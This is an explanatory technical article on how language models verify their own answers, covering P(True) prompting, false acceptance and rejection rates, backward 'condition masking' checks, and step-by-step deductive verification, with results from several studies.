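# Self-verification by language models and the effect of worked examples on their true-or-false judgements

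## How a language model is asked to check its own answer

In self-verification, a language model judges whether its own answer is correct. The model first acts as the *solver*, producing a candidate answer to a question. It then acts as the *checker*, taking the question and the candidate answer and returning a *verdict* of true or false (some prompts use yes or no, or correct or incorrect). Developers use the verdict to choose among several answers or to withhold a doubtful one. The procedure is inexpensive because it needs no human expert, answer key or second model.

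### From a prompt to an answer

A language model is a program that takes a text, the *prompt*, and assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, a token being a word or a piece of one. It first computes a raw score $z_i$ for each token $i$. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the *temperature*, which the user sets. Suppose only three tokens are possible and their scores are 2, 1 and 0. At $T=1$ their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At $T=0.5$ the first token's probability rises to about 0.87 and the other two fall.

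The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore diverge at an early token and end in different answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

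Temperature affects the accuracy of a model's answers as well as their variety. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) asked Llama-3-8B, a small model, 5,000 trivia questions. It answered 59.2% correctly at a temperature of 0.1 and 33.6% at 2.0. A low temperature also makes a model repeat the same answer, so the repetition is not evidence that the answer is right.

*Chain of thought* is reasoning that the model writes out before its final answer. Each new token depends on all the text before it, so the model can use earlier steps in later ones. It can therefore do a long calculation in short steps, though an early mistake also stays in the text. Recent models often write such reasoning without being asked, and some of it looks like checking. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, searched solvers' outputs for phrases such as "let me check" and found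 them in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 models, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models. Newer models have therefore often checked an answer once before any separate check begins.

A *worked example* is a solved case placed in the prompt before the real one. Prompting is called *zero-shot* when it includes no examples, *one-shot* when it includes one, and *few-shot* when it includes several. The examples don't change the model's parameters and are only part of the text it continues. An example for solving a problem contains a question and its answer, while an example for checking an answer contains a question, a candidate answer and a verdict of true or false. A set of checking examples therefore also contains a particular mix of true and false verdicts.

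### A complete checking prompt

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used a short format for the check. Here it is with a different question filled in:

```
Question: What is the capital of Australia?
Proposed Answer: Sydney
Is the proposed answer:
 (A) True
 (B) False
The proposed answer is:
```

The capital is Canberra, so a good checker answers (B). The prompt ends just before the verdict, so the model's probabilities for the next token contain its judgement. *P(True)* is the probability it gives to "true" at that point. The prompt doesn't identify "Sydney" as the model's own answer, and Kadavath and colleagues note that language models typically have no explicit way to distinguish their own tokens from someone else's.

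Some of the probability goes to tokens that are neither option. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, whose prompt calls for the word True or False, deals with this by adding up the probabilities of the spellings of each word (capitalised, with a leading space and so on) and comparing only the two totals:

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p_{\text{True}}}{p_{\text{True}} + p_{\text{False}}}$$

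If the model assigns a probability of 0.24 to "true", 0.56 to "false" and 0.20 to all other tokens, P(True) is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.56), or 0.30. The calculation involves no sampling, so the same prompt gives the same number each time. Because P(True) can take any value from 0 to 1, a user can choose the minimum for accepting an answer, such as 0.5 or 0.9.

The alternative is to let the checker reason first. Lu and colleagues had each checker write a chain of thought at a temperature of 0.7 and end with "correct" or "incorrect" in a box, and they discarded outputs that lacked the box. This verdict can rest on a recalculation, which is impossible with P(True) because it is read off before the model writes anything. But the verdict is sampled only once, so a second run may reverse it. To get a score, one can run the check several times and count the "correct" verdicts, or ask the checker for a grade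 instead.

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on school and competition mathematics, using models that are now old. Each model answered every question 128 times, and the researchers kept the answers that the same model rated well. Filtering by the probability of the word "Correct" failed to raise accuracy for some medium-sized models, including Qwen-1.5 with 14 and 32 billion parameters, whereas filtering after a chain of thought raised it for every medium-sized and large model. The scores from the two methods correlated only weakly. Written scores were also flawed, because on a scale from 1 to 10 every model examined gave 10 more often than any other score.

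### Two kinds of error, and the threshold between them

The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong answers that a checker marks as correct, and the *false rejection rate* is the share of right answers that it marks as wrong. Lu and colleagues use the statistical names, false positive rate and false negative rate. The invented figures below are for a solver that answered 100 questions, 60 right and 40 wrong.

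| Checker | Right answers accepted (of 60) | Wrong answers accepted (of 40) | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker A, accepts if P(True) is above 0.5 | 54 | 12 | 10% | 30% |
| Checker A, accepts if P(True) is above 0.8 | 42 | 4 | 30% | 10% |
| Checker B, accepts if P(True) is above 0.5 | 54 | 4 | 10% | 10% |
| A checker that always says true | 60 | 40 | 0% | 100% |

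Each rate has its own denominator. Checker A in the first row accepts 12 of 40 wrong answers, or 30%. Of the 66 answers it accepts, 12 are wrong, or 18%, and that figure depends on how good the solver was.

The first two rows show checker A with the same scores but a higher *threshold*, the amount of evidence it needs before it says true, so it accepts fewer right answers and fewer wrong ones. Checker B accepts as many right answers as A does in the first row but only a third as many wrong ones, because it has better *discrimination*, meaning that its scores separate right answers from wrong ones more widely.

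Signal detection theory, a method that psychologists developed for judgements under uncertainty, puts a number on each. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas, in which $H$ is the share of right answers accepted, $F$ is the false acceptance rate, and $z$ converts a proportion into a distance on the bell curve:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

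$d'$ measures discrimination and $c$ measures the threshold. Checker A has a $d'$ of 1.81 in both rows, while its $c$ rises from −0.38 (lenient) to +0.38 (strict). Checker B has a $d'$ of 2.56. The formulas assume that the scores of right and wrong answers have the same spread. Cacioli found unequal spreads in all 42 conditions tested, so a $d'$ computed from one pair of rates is an approximation.

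Plain accuracy mixes the two quantities. In the table, checker A gives 82 correct verdicts with the lower threshold and 78 with the higher one. If the solver had got only 20 questions right, the same thresholds would give 74 and 86, reversing the order even though the checker had not changed. In the extreme case, a model that rejects every claim makes no mistakes on false claims but cannot tell them from true ones, as *GeoContext* (2026) points out for models that screen claims about locations. Dong and colleagues report two models that accuracy does not distinguish. On a test of when to call a software tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies (the average over the two kinds of case) of 0.65 and 0.64, but the first hardly ever called the tool and the second called it most of the time.

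The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. Phalod tested small models on multiple-choice questions and measured AUROCs for P(True) from 0.36, which is worse than guessing, to 0.89. AUROC does not depend on the threshold for accepting an answer, so a checker with a high AUROC can still accept nearly every answer.

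The threshold depends on the prompt as well as the model. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether a text was written by AI, and the prompt stated how common AI texts were. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the threshold in 48 of 72 comparisons, always towards answering "AI". In the other 24, the models gave nearly every text the same label at either share. Discrimination changed little on average and in no consistent direction, though the change was statistically detectable in 28 comparisons.

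A model's bias towards one answer word also shifts the threshold. Dong and colleagues separated this *label bias* from real caution by reversing the question, so that answering "no" meant choosing to act. In four of the 16 models they tested, bias towards "no" explained most of the apparent caution.

### What would make a check independent

Suppose that 20 of the solver's 40 wrong answers came from slips in arithmetic and 20 from a misreading of the question. A check is *independent* of the solver if, given that the answer is wrong, the checker's chance of error does not depend on what misled the solver:

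$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong},\ \text{cause of the error}) = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong})$$

An independent checker with a false acceptance rate of 30% would accept, on average, six of the slips and six of the misreadings. A checker prone to the same misreading might accept two of the slips and ten of the misreadings. Its false acceptance rate is also 30%, so the two checkers would look the same in the table above, but a second check would distinguish them. Suppose each checker judges all the answers again, independently of its first judgements and with the same acceptance rate for each kind of error. On average, 3.6 wrong answers would pass both rounds with the independent checker and 5.2 with the other, and nearly all of those 5.2 would be misreadings.

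The theory of juries has long faced the same problem. Condorcet's jury theorem holds that as a jury grows, its majority verdict becomes almost certain to be correct, provided that the jurors are better than chance and vote independently. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, show that independence requires the truth itself to be the latest common cause of the votes. Courtroom juries don't meet this condition, because all the jurors have seen the same evidence, which can mislead them together. A solver and a checker that are the same model have more in common than jurors do, because they share both the wording of the question and everything the model absorbed in training.

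An *own-error effect* occurs when a checker is more likely to accept a wrong answer because it produced that answer itself. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports one for questions about medical images. A mistake shared by the answerer and the checker isn't always a sign of this effect, since some wrong answers are plausible enough to fool any checker.

### Why checking looks easier than solving

Take the equation $x^3 - 4x^2 + x + 6 = 0$. Finding a root takes some search or a factorisation. Checking the candidate $x = 3$ takes one substitution: 27 − 36 + 3 + 6 = 0. The candidate $x = 4$ gives 10 and fails. Besides being shorter, the check uses different operations from the solution, so a mistake in the factorisation has no reason to reappear in it. (It does have a limit. It shows that 3 is a root, and is silent on the other two.)

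Many problems in computer science have solutions that appear hard to find but are quick to check. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes methods that sample many answers and keep the best as relying on the assumption that verifying an answer is easier than generating one.

A model may be unable to check its answers even when the check is easy. Song and colleagues tested models on 288 small Sudoku puzzles, where checking only means looking for repeated digits. Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters solved 8.8% of them unaided, and discarding the answers it judged wrong raised that by 17 percentage points. The versions with 7 billion parameters or fewer did not improve with this filtering.

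Factual answers may not be checkable by substitution. To check "Kalai was born on 15 June", a model must already have learned something about the date. Kalai and colleagues argue that producing valid statements is generally harder than classifying them, because to produce one a model must in effect judge every statement it could make instead. They prove that, up to small corrections, a model's error rate when generating statements is at least twice its error rate when sorting valid statements from random false ones. The sorting uses the probability the model assigns to each statement, with no checking prompt. But birthdays follow no pattern, so a model fails at both tasks when the date is missing from its training data.

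Song and colleagues concluded that self-checking adds almost nothing on factual questions, but later work makes that conclusion look too broad. They found that filtering by the model's own verdict changed the accuracy of the Qwen-2 models by less than one percentage point on 3,610 trivia questions. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them during training. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it. GPT 5.4 showed the same gap on the scores of basketball games from around 2013. It gave the right score half the time, but when it was shown a score to judge, it accepted the correct one 80% of the time and rejected an incorrect one 88% of the time. It could neither produce nor recognise old lottery numbers, which few texts repeat. When training replaced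 an old answer with a new one, the open models went on accepting both.

The two results do not directly conflict, because Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong candidates themselves, while Song and colleagues had each model judge answers it had just given. Self-verification always involves the second task, which is probably harder. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own samples may lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid answers, which would make wrong answers from another source easier for it to spot.

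The usefulness of such a check therefore depends on whether it separates right answers from wrong ones, rather than just accepting more or fewer of both. It also depends on whether the checker makes mistakes on the same questions that the model answered wrongly.

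## Checking an answer against the premises by working backwards

A checker that solves the question again from the beginning may repeat the solver's mistake. Working backwards uses a different calculation, in which the checker assumes the candidate answer is correct and tries to recover the facts in the question. *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) turned this school method into a procedure that needs only prompts, with no extra training. The experiments were run in late 2022 on early OpenAI models, so the figures are dated, but later methods still build on the procedure.

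### The procedure

In one of their prompts, Shawn has five toys, his mother and father each give him two more, and the question is how many he has now. Suppose the solver answers 9 on some attempts and 7 on others, where it leaves out one parent's gift. The method then works as follows.

1. The solver answers the question five times ($K=5$).
2. The model rewrites the question and each candidate answer as a statement, such as "He has 9 toys now".
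3. A program builds checking questions in one of two ways. For *true-false item verification*, it shows the checker all the premises plus the new statement and asks whether they are correct. For *condition mask verification*, it replaces one number in the question with X and asks for the value of X, then does the same with the next number.
4. The checker answers each checking question ten times ($P=10$), and the program counts the "true" verdicts or the runs in which X matches the hidden number.
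5. The candidate with the highest count becomes the final answer.

When X replaces the 5 in the premises, the candidate answer 9 gives X + 4 = 9, so X is 5, which matches the hidden number. The candidate answer 7 gives X = 3, which doesn't match.

Let $\mathcal{X}$ stand for the premises, $f_r$ for the $r$-th of the $R$ premises that the program hides, $f_y$ for the statement made from candidate $y$, and $M_p$ for the checker's output on run $p$. The bracket $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when its content is true and 0 otherwise. The two scores are:

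$$\text{Score}_{\text{mask}}(y)=\sum_{p=1}^{P}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\mathbf{1}\big[M_p(\mathcal{X}-f_r+f_y)=f_r\big]$$

$$\text{Score}_{\text{true-false}}(y)=\sum_{p=1}^{P}\mathbf{1}\big[M_p(\mathcal{X}+f_y)=\text{true}\big]$$

The labels in the published paper appear to be swapped. The paper labels the double sum as true-false verification, but the sum removes a premise and compares the result with that premise, which is the masking method.

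Masking can take many runs. At ten runs per check, a question with four numbers and five different candidate answers needs 5 × 4 × 10 = 200 runs, against 50 for the true-false version. Weng and colleagues found some improvement with only two runs per check, and the gains had slowed by ten runs.

Both versions choose between candidate answers to the same question, so neither needs a threshold. If the checker outputs "true" too often, every candidate's count rises, but their order stays the same unless the counts reach the maximum and tie. With masking, the checker outputs a number instead of a verdict and the program does the comparison, so a bias towards the word "true" cannot affect the choice.

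### Fitting each premise, and fitting all of them

The premises x + y = 10 and x − y = 2 give x = 6 and y = 4, but a solver might propose x = 7.

| Check | Candidate x = 7 | Candidate x = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Can x + y = 10 be true? | Yes, if y = 3 | Yes, if y = 4 |
| Can x − y = 2 be true? | Yes, if y = 5 | Yes, if y = 4 |
| Hide the 10 and recover it | y = 5, so X = 12 (no match) | y = 4, so X = 10 (match) |
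| Hide the 2 and recover it | y = 3, so X = 4 (no match) | y = 4, so X = 2 (match) |

A checker that tests x = 7 against each of the two premises separately will correctly accept it both times, even though the premises then require different values of y. Hiding the 10 exposes the conflict because the checker must calculate y from the other premise and substitute it into the first.

*Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (2025), which proposes having a model verify a candidate before it solves the problem, expresses the requirement in set notation. If $S(c_i)$ is the set of answers that satisfy constraint $c_i$, the correct answers are those in every set:

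$$S^*=\bigcap_i S(c_i)$$

In the example above, this works only if an "answer" means a pair (x, y). The pairs that satisfy each premise then form a line, and the two lines cross at (6, 4). If the answer is x alone, every number is consistent with each premise taken separately, so intersecting the two sets rules out nothing.

Weng and colleagues' true-false question covers all the premises together, so a careful checker would reject x = 7 there too. But it would have to notice the conflict unprompted, whereas masking gives it a specific calculation to do. In one of their examples, a recipe needs six lemons per gallon of lemonade, and Tim is making four ordinary gallons and one that is twice as tart, so he needs 36 lemons (24 + 12). The true-false checker calculated 48 for the tart gallon, compared that with 36 and wrongly answered "false". The masking checker hid the amount of juice per gallon,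 set up an equation with 36 on one side, and recovered the hidden value, 1.

### Consistency and entailment

A candidate answer may fit all the premises together and still be wrong. A candidate is *consistent* with the premises if it and all the premises are true in at least one possible situation. The premises *entail* the candidate if it is true in every possible situation where all the premises are true.

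Suppose Ann is taller than Ben and Ann is taller than Cal, and the question is who is the shortest of the three. The premises don't settle this, because "Ben" and "Cal" are both consistent with them. A checker that tests only whether the answer and the premises can all be true together should therefore accept either one. To test entailment, the checker has to assume that the candidate answer is false and look for a contradiction. If the candidate is "Ben", it finds none, because Cal may be the shortest, so the premises do not entail "Ben".

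The two notions coincide when exactly one answer is possible, as in most school word problems. If 6 is the only value of x that fits, showing that 6 fits is enough. That makes arithmetic a favourable case for backward checking. Where a question has several solutions, like the cubic equation in the previous section, substitution cannot show that none is missing. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, calls this a completeness blind spot and adds that no amount of extra sampling closes it. (Methods that check a solution step by step aim at entailment instead, by asking whether each step follows from the premises it cites.)

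For everyday knowledge, the check can be weaker than a test of consistency. Weng and colleagues tested their method on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about ordinary life, and asked the checker whether a statement such as "Television requires cable" was "normal". This tests plausibility, and wrong options in a multiple-choice test are usually plausible.

### Numbers that cannot be recovered

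Masking works only if the answer and the remaining premises determine the hidden number, and often they do not. Weng and colleagues give the example of Dana, who earns $13 an hour and works 9 hours on Friday, 10 on Saturday and 3 on Sunday. The task is to find her weekend earnings, which are 13 × (10 + 3) = $169. If a program hides the 9, the checker can only guess it, because any number of hours on Friday is compatible with $169.

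If the answer is a function $g(v_1,\dots,v_R)$ of the numbers in the question, the checker can recover $v_r$ only if different values of $v_r$ give different answers. It therefore cannot recover an irrelevant number, and if the answer is rounded, it can only narrow a relevant number to a range. For example, 40 eggs fill 6 boxes of six with some left over, but any number of eggs from 36 to 41 would fill exactly 6 boxes.

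Redundant numbers cause the opposite problem. If a question gives a rectangle's sides as 3 and 4 and its area as 12, and asks for the perimeter, the checker can recover the 12 by multiplying the sides, so it gets a match whatever perimeter the solver proposed.

These numbers do little harm when the method only ranks candidates. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification* that a superfluous number is probably unpredictable whichever candidate the checker receives, so the useful numbers decide the order. The harm comes when someone uses the count to accept or reject a single answer. Dana's correct $169 scored only 19 out of a possible 40, including 0 with the Friday hours hidden and 8 with the Saturday hours hidden, so a rule that required half the possible matches would reject it.

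*ReverseMath* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) creates new mathematics problems by hiding a number in an existing problem and supplying that problem's answer. It then discards any new problem for which a language model reports that there is no unique answer or that the text reveals the hidden number. A self-verification system could apply the same screen before it counts matches, though the screening model can also be wrong.

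### What the 2022 experiments found

The main test used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that take several steps. With chain of thought alone, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 60.8% of them, and using masking to choose among five candidate answers raised that to 65.1%. The average gain across all eight problem sets was 2.3 percentage points, with larger gains on arithmetic than on common-sense or date questions.

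These gains combine the effects of checking and of drawing five candidates, which gives the model more chances to be right before it checks anything. Weng and colleagues therefore also separately examined the cases in which the five candidates included both the right answer and at least one wrong one.

| Problem set | Mixed cases | Random choice | Single answer at temperature 0 | Backward check |
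|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 601 | 35.7% | 53.4% | 58.9% |
| SVAMP | 274 | 39.4% | 51.5% | 58.4% |
| AQuA | 123 | 36.9% | 50.3% | 51.2% |
| AddSub | 77 | 46.9% | 56.7% | 74.0% |
| MultiArith | 73 | 45.6% | 71.2% | 89.0% |
| SingleEq | 51 | 43.3% | 51.0% | 74.5% |

The check beats random choice on every dataset, so it does separate right answers from wrong ones, but random choice is a weak baseline. On the harder datasets, GSM8K and AQuA, the check was only 5.5 and 0.9 points better than the model's answer at temperature 0, when it always picks the most likely token. The large gains came from simpler arithmetic, where there were few mixed cases.

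*Majority voting*, also known as self-consistency, samples many solutions and keeps the most common answer. With the same model, it solved 78.0% of GSM8K, compared with 65.1% for the backward check. When Weng and colleagues used the check to choose between the vote's top two answers, accuracy rose to 78.3%, a difference of about four questions in 1,319. On the other arithmetic datasets, adding the check improved accuracy by 0 to 0.4 points, apparently because the vote already reflected most of the information the check provided.

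On arithmetic, masking a number generally worked better than asking a true-false question, and masking several numbers in turn usually worked better than masking only one. A program that can't tell which numbers matter may mask one that doesn't, such as Dana's Friday hours. Checking did not help models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters and sometimes made them less accurate. Large size alone was not enough for checking to help, since the older code-davinci-001, with 175 billion parameters, only went from 13.8% to 13.9% on GSM8K.

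Reducing the number of worked examples from eight to two had little effect. The method kept 99.6% of its accuracy, compared with 98.7% for chain of thought without checking. Using two examples for solving and two for checking was also more accurate than using eight for solving alone, though checking takes many more calls to the model.

Weng and colleagues warn that writing the prompts by hand "may introduce bias". The true-false prompt for word problems has eight worked examples, four true and four false, which guards against the simplest kind of label bias. The shorter one for algebra contains an arithmetic slip, with 8 × 2 where the reasoning needs 8 × 3, although its verdict is still right. In the masking prompt for word problems, every example starts from a correct answer, so none shows a calculation that ends in a mismatch. Weng and colleagues varied the number of examples but not the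 mix of verdicts, so their results don't show how much the mix matters.

### Simpler questions and combined votes

Jiang and colleagues suspected the rewriting step, since a model can garble the question when it turns it into a statement. Their version, FOBAR, leaves the question as it is apart from the hidden number. It then adds a fixed sentence that supplies the candidate and asks for the value of x. It also keeps the votes. If $P_F$ is a candidate's share of the solver's votes and $P_B$ is its share of the successful recoveries, the final score is:

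$$P(\hat A)\propto P_F(\hat A)^{\alpha}\,P_B(\hat A)^{1-\alpha},\qquad \alpha=0.5$$

One example asks for the smallest of three consecutive odd numbers whose sum is 69. Of 40 solutions, 24 gave 23 and 16 gave 21, so a majority vote picks the wrong answer. When the 69 was hidden and the model worked backwards from each answer, all ten runs from 21 recovered 69, while all ten from 23 gave 75. The formula multiplies an answer's share of votes by its share of recoveries, so an answer with almost no recoveries cannot win on votes.

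In the same experiments, the researchers re-ran the 2022 method on newer models, using it to choose between the top two candidates of a majority vote. On average over six sets of problems, it did worse than the vote alone with every model and prompt. The loss was about 5 points with text-davinci-003, between 2 and 3 with GPT-3.5-Turbo, and at most 0.4 with GPT-4. This contradicts the small gains that Weng and colleagues reported, though the researchers had a rival method to promote.

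With the standard chain-of-thought prompt, FOBAR did better than voting by an average of 2.1 points for text-davinci-003, 1.1 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 0.3 for GPT-4. These small gains are some evidence that working backwards adds information. Extra computation alone does not explain them, because Jiang and colleagues found that accuracy from voting stopped rising as they sampled more solutions.

Choosing among candidate answers cannot help when none of them is correct. With GPT-3.5-Turbo and a prompt of longer worked examples, majority voting failed on 505 questions, and for 211 of them no attempt had produced the right answer. FOBAR reduced the failures to 451.

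### How well models recover a hidden number

A backward check depends on the checker's ability to reason backwards, which was poor in 2023. Deb, Oza and colleagues (2023), in *Fill in the Blank*, gave models the correct answer to a problem and asked them to find a number missing from the problem. On GSM8K, GPT-4 solved 92.8% of the original problems but found the missing number in only 38.6% of the backward versions. GPT-3.5-Turbo found it in 10.8%, and in 36.1% when prompted to restate the blank as an unknown x and the answer as a known fact. A check that used a single backward run would therefore have rejected most correct answers.

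Wrong candidates sometimes passed as well. Jiang and colleagues found that their checkers recovered the hidden number about twice as often from a right candidate as from a wrong one. At that ratio, a single match doubles the odds that a candidate is right, raising an even chance to about two in three. The ratio could be lower between two candidates for the same question, because wrong candidates come disproportionately from hard questions, where the hidden number is difficult to recover even from a right candidate.

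The gap between the two directions has since nearly closed on easy problems. Zhao and colleagues found that Gemma3-27B solved 95.0% of GSM8K problems forwards and 96.1% backwards, while Qwen2.5-32B solved 96.4% and 95.6%. They kept only reversed problems in which Gemini-3-Flash had recovered the hidden number, which excluded some of the hardest. A gap remains on harder problems, such as those from the American mathematics competition AIME. DeepSeek-R1-32B solved 56.8% of the 2024 problems but 37.5% of the reversed versions. Checking by working backwards has therefore become reliable mainly on problems that models now rarely get wrong.

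### Choosing one key condition

Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Correct with Key Condition Verification*, hide only one premise and try to choose a relevant one. For arithmetic, a separate language model measures how close each sentence of the problem is in meaning to the final question, and the program hides a number from the closest sentence, picking at random if there are several. For factual and common-sense questions, the model itself selects the most relevant name or concept to hide.

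Masking can also be applied to conditions that are not numbers. One example asks who plays Skylar in the television series *Lab Rats: Elite Force*, and the solver answers Paris Berelc. The checker receives the proposed answer and the question with "Skylar" replaced by X, and returns "Skylar Storm". An exact comparison with "Skylar" would fail, so the model judges whether X could also be "Skylar Storm" if the original condition is "Skylar". This makes the check more flexible but brings back a true-or-false verdict and any bias that goes with it.

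If the check fails, the program adds the answer to a list and asks the solver to try again, with a hint that the answer is probably not on the list. It stops when an answer passes, when the solver repeats its last answer, or after three rounds. The method, called ProCo, raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K from 78.6% to 87.1%, and GPT-4's from 95.5% to 97.6%.

These gains come from the whole loop, including the hint and the extra attempts, so they do not show how well the check alone separates right answers from wrong ones. An analysis of changed answers comes closer. On GSM8K, ProCo changed a right answer to a wrong one in 2.5% of cases and a wrong answer to a right one in 8.2%. With a plain instruction to review the answer and find mistakes, the figures were 9.1% and 7.6%. ProCo's figures imply a net gain of 5.7 points, which is smaller than the 8.5 points in the main results. ProCo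 also beat a majority vote on GSM8K and on common-sense questions, but the vote used only three samples.

Later methods change what the checker has to reconstruct. In *ProgCo* (2025), the model writes a short checking program and carries it out itself. If a problem asks for the speed needed on the rest of a journey, the program starts from the proposed speed, computes the average for the whole trip and compares it with the average given in the question. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) describes a second model, trained to predict the solver's reasoning from the question and the answer. The score is the average log-probability per token that this model assigns to the reasoning, and computing it takes one pass instead of dozens of sampled checks. However, the second model needs special training, and avoiding that was the main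 convenience of the 2022 method.

### A misreading that works in both directions

The correct answer to "Tom has 12 marbles, 4 fewer than Ann. How many does Ann have?" is 16. A solver that misreads "fewer" as "more" subtracts 4 and gets 8.

The program hides the 12, and the checker reads that Tom has X marbles, 4 fewer than Ann, and that Ann has 8. If it misreads "fewer" as the solver did, it adds 4 to 8 and recovers 12. With the 4 hidden, it subtracts 8 from 12 and recovers 4. The wrong answer, 8, therefore passes both checks, while the right answer, 16, fails the first because the same misreading gives 20 instead of 12. The check would catch an arithmetic slip, though. If the solver had read the problem correctly but added 12 and 4 to get 15, the checker would subtract 4 and get 11 instead of 12.

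Repeated runs help only if the checker misreads the sentence in fewer than half of them. Suppose it does so in a share $q$ of its runs. With two hidden numbers and ten runs for each, the wrong candidate, 8, gets $20q$ matches on average, and the right one, 16, gets $20(1-q)$. At $q=0.3$ the right answer leads 14 to 6, and at $q=0.7$ it trails 6 to 14. If the solver misreads the sentence equally often, a majority vote among its answers will usually select the same answer, and the backward check adds nothing. The check helps when reversing the question makes the misreading less likely.

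Researchers who pair an answer with a generated checker have described the same failure. *LLM-based Satisfiability Checking of String Requirements by Consistent Data and Checker Generation* (2025), on producing text that meets a list of requirements, calls it critical when the output and its checker "are flawed but agree". By contrast, *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (2025), in which a model translates a logic puzzle into a formal program and also writes concrete test cases for it, considers it unlikely that both contain the same error. With GPT-4, every answer that passed was correct. With GPT-3.5, five wrong answers passed on two of the test sets, for various reasons.

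Using a second language model as the checker does not by itself remove the problem. Yin argues that such a model is external to the solver but not independent of it, because both produce errors by the same mechanism. Zhao and colleagues found that the problems a model solves forwards but not backwards overlapped more between models of the same family than between families. A checker from the solver's own family would therefore tend to reject many of the same right answers as the solver would.

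## Checking each step or claim on its own

Working backwards tests a candidate answer but not the reasoning behind it, and mistakes in the reasoning can cancel out. One school problem is to find how much more likely a die is to show a number above 3 on one roll than even numbers on two rolls in a row. The right calculation is 50% − 25% = 25%. GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT in 2023, wrongly put the two chances at 1/3 and 1/12, but their difference is also 25%. Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use this solution to show why a checker should examine every step.

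### Numbered premises and cited steps

When they asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether a whole solution was correct, it said yes almost every time. They suspected that irrelevant text was distracting it, since a step usually depends on only a few earlier statements. Their remedy is a format called Natural Program, in which the solver numbers the facts in the question and then cites the ones that each step uses. A short solution looks like this:

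```
#1. Pens cost $2 each.
#2. Mia buys 6 pens.
#3. Mia pays with a $20 note.
#4. How much change does she get?
#5. (by #1 #2) The pens cost 6 × $2 = $12.
#6. (by #3 #4 #5) Final step: her change is $20 − $12 = $8.
```

The check then works as follows.

1. A program takes one step and the statements it cites. For step 5, the checker sees only statements 1, 2 and 5.
2. The checker reasons about the step and ends with "yes" or "no". (Its prompt also includes one worked example.)
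3. The checker judges the same step three times, and the majority decides.
4. The solution passes only if every step passes.

If $V(s_i)$ is 1 when step $i$ follows from its premises and 0 otherwise, the last rule for a solution $S$ with $m$ steps is:

$$V(S)=V(s_1)\wedge V(s_2)\wedge\dots\wedge V(s_m)$$

Each check is a test of entailment, though the checker may also use common knowledge, such as the number of days in November. To choose an answer, the system samples ten solutions, discards those that fail and takes a majority vote among the rest. If none pass, it can reply "unknown".

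### What the step checks caught

Ling and colleagues used six sets of problems: four in mathematics, one about dates, and one that asks for the last letters of several words joined together. For each set, they had GPT-3.5-turbo judge 50 solutions that human annotators had labelled valid and 50 they had labelled flawed. The table gives averages over the six sets. Its last column applies the formula for $d'$ from the first section to those averages, so it is only a rough guide to discrimination.

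| What the checker saw | Valid solutions accepted | Flawed solutions caught | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole solution at once | 97% | 7% | 0.4 |
| One step, with all premises and earlier steps | 66% | 48% | 0.4 |
| One step, with only the statements it cites | 85% | 54% | 1.1 |

Checking single steps instead of whole solutions made the checker much stricter, but by this measure no better at separating valid solutions from flawed ones. The improvement came from removing the statements that the step did not cite. The comparison with whole solutions is inexact because those were ordinary chains of thought and the checking prompt had two worked examples instead of one.

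Even the best version accepted 46% of the flawed solutions. It caught 84% of those in GSM8K, the grade-school word problems from the previous section, but 40% in AddSub, a simpler arithmetic set, and 6% in the last-letter task. Ling and colleagues suggest that the method does poorly on the last-letter task because each step depends on all the earlier ones, so little can be left out when checking it.

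Taking more votes per step hardly raised detection. On AddSub, going from one vote to ten raised the share of valid solutions accepted from 86% to 92%, but the share of flawed ones caught rose only from 38% to 40%, a difference of one solution in 50. If the checker had a 38% chance of catching any given faulty step on each run, a majority vote over three runs would catch about 32%, and votes over more runs would catch fewer. Since detection did not fall, the checker probably catches some faults nearly every time and misses others nearly every time.

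Ling and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo label 2,000 such steps, then used them to train Vicuna-13B, a small open model, as a checker. The share of flawed solutions Vicuna caught rose from 29% to 74%, while the share of valid ones it accepted fell from 84% to 58%. It became better at telling flawed solutions from valid ones ($d'$ rose from about 0.4 to 0.8), but much of the change came from a stricter threshold for accepting solutions.

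### Why final answers did not improve

Discarding the solutions that failed the check made the final answers slightly less accurate. On the last-letter task, for example, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 92.6%.

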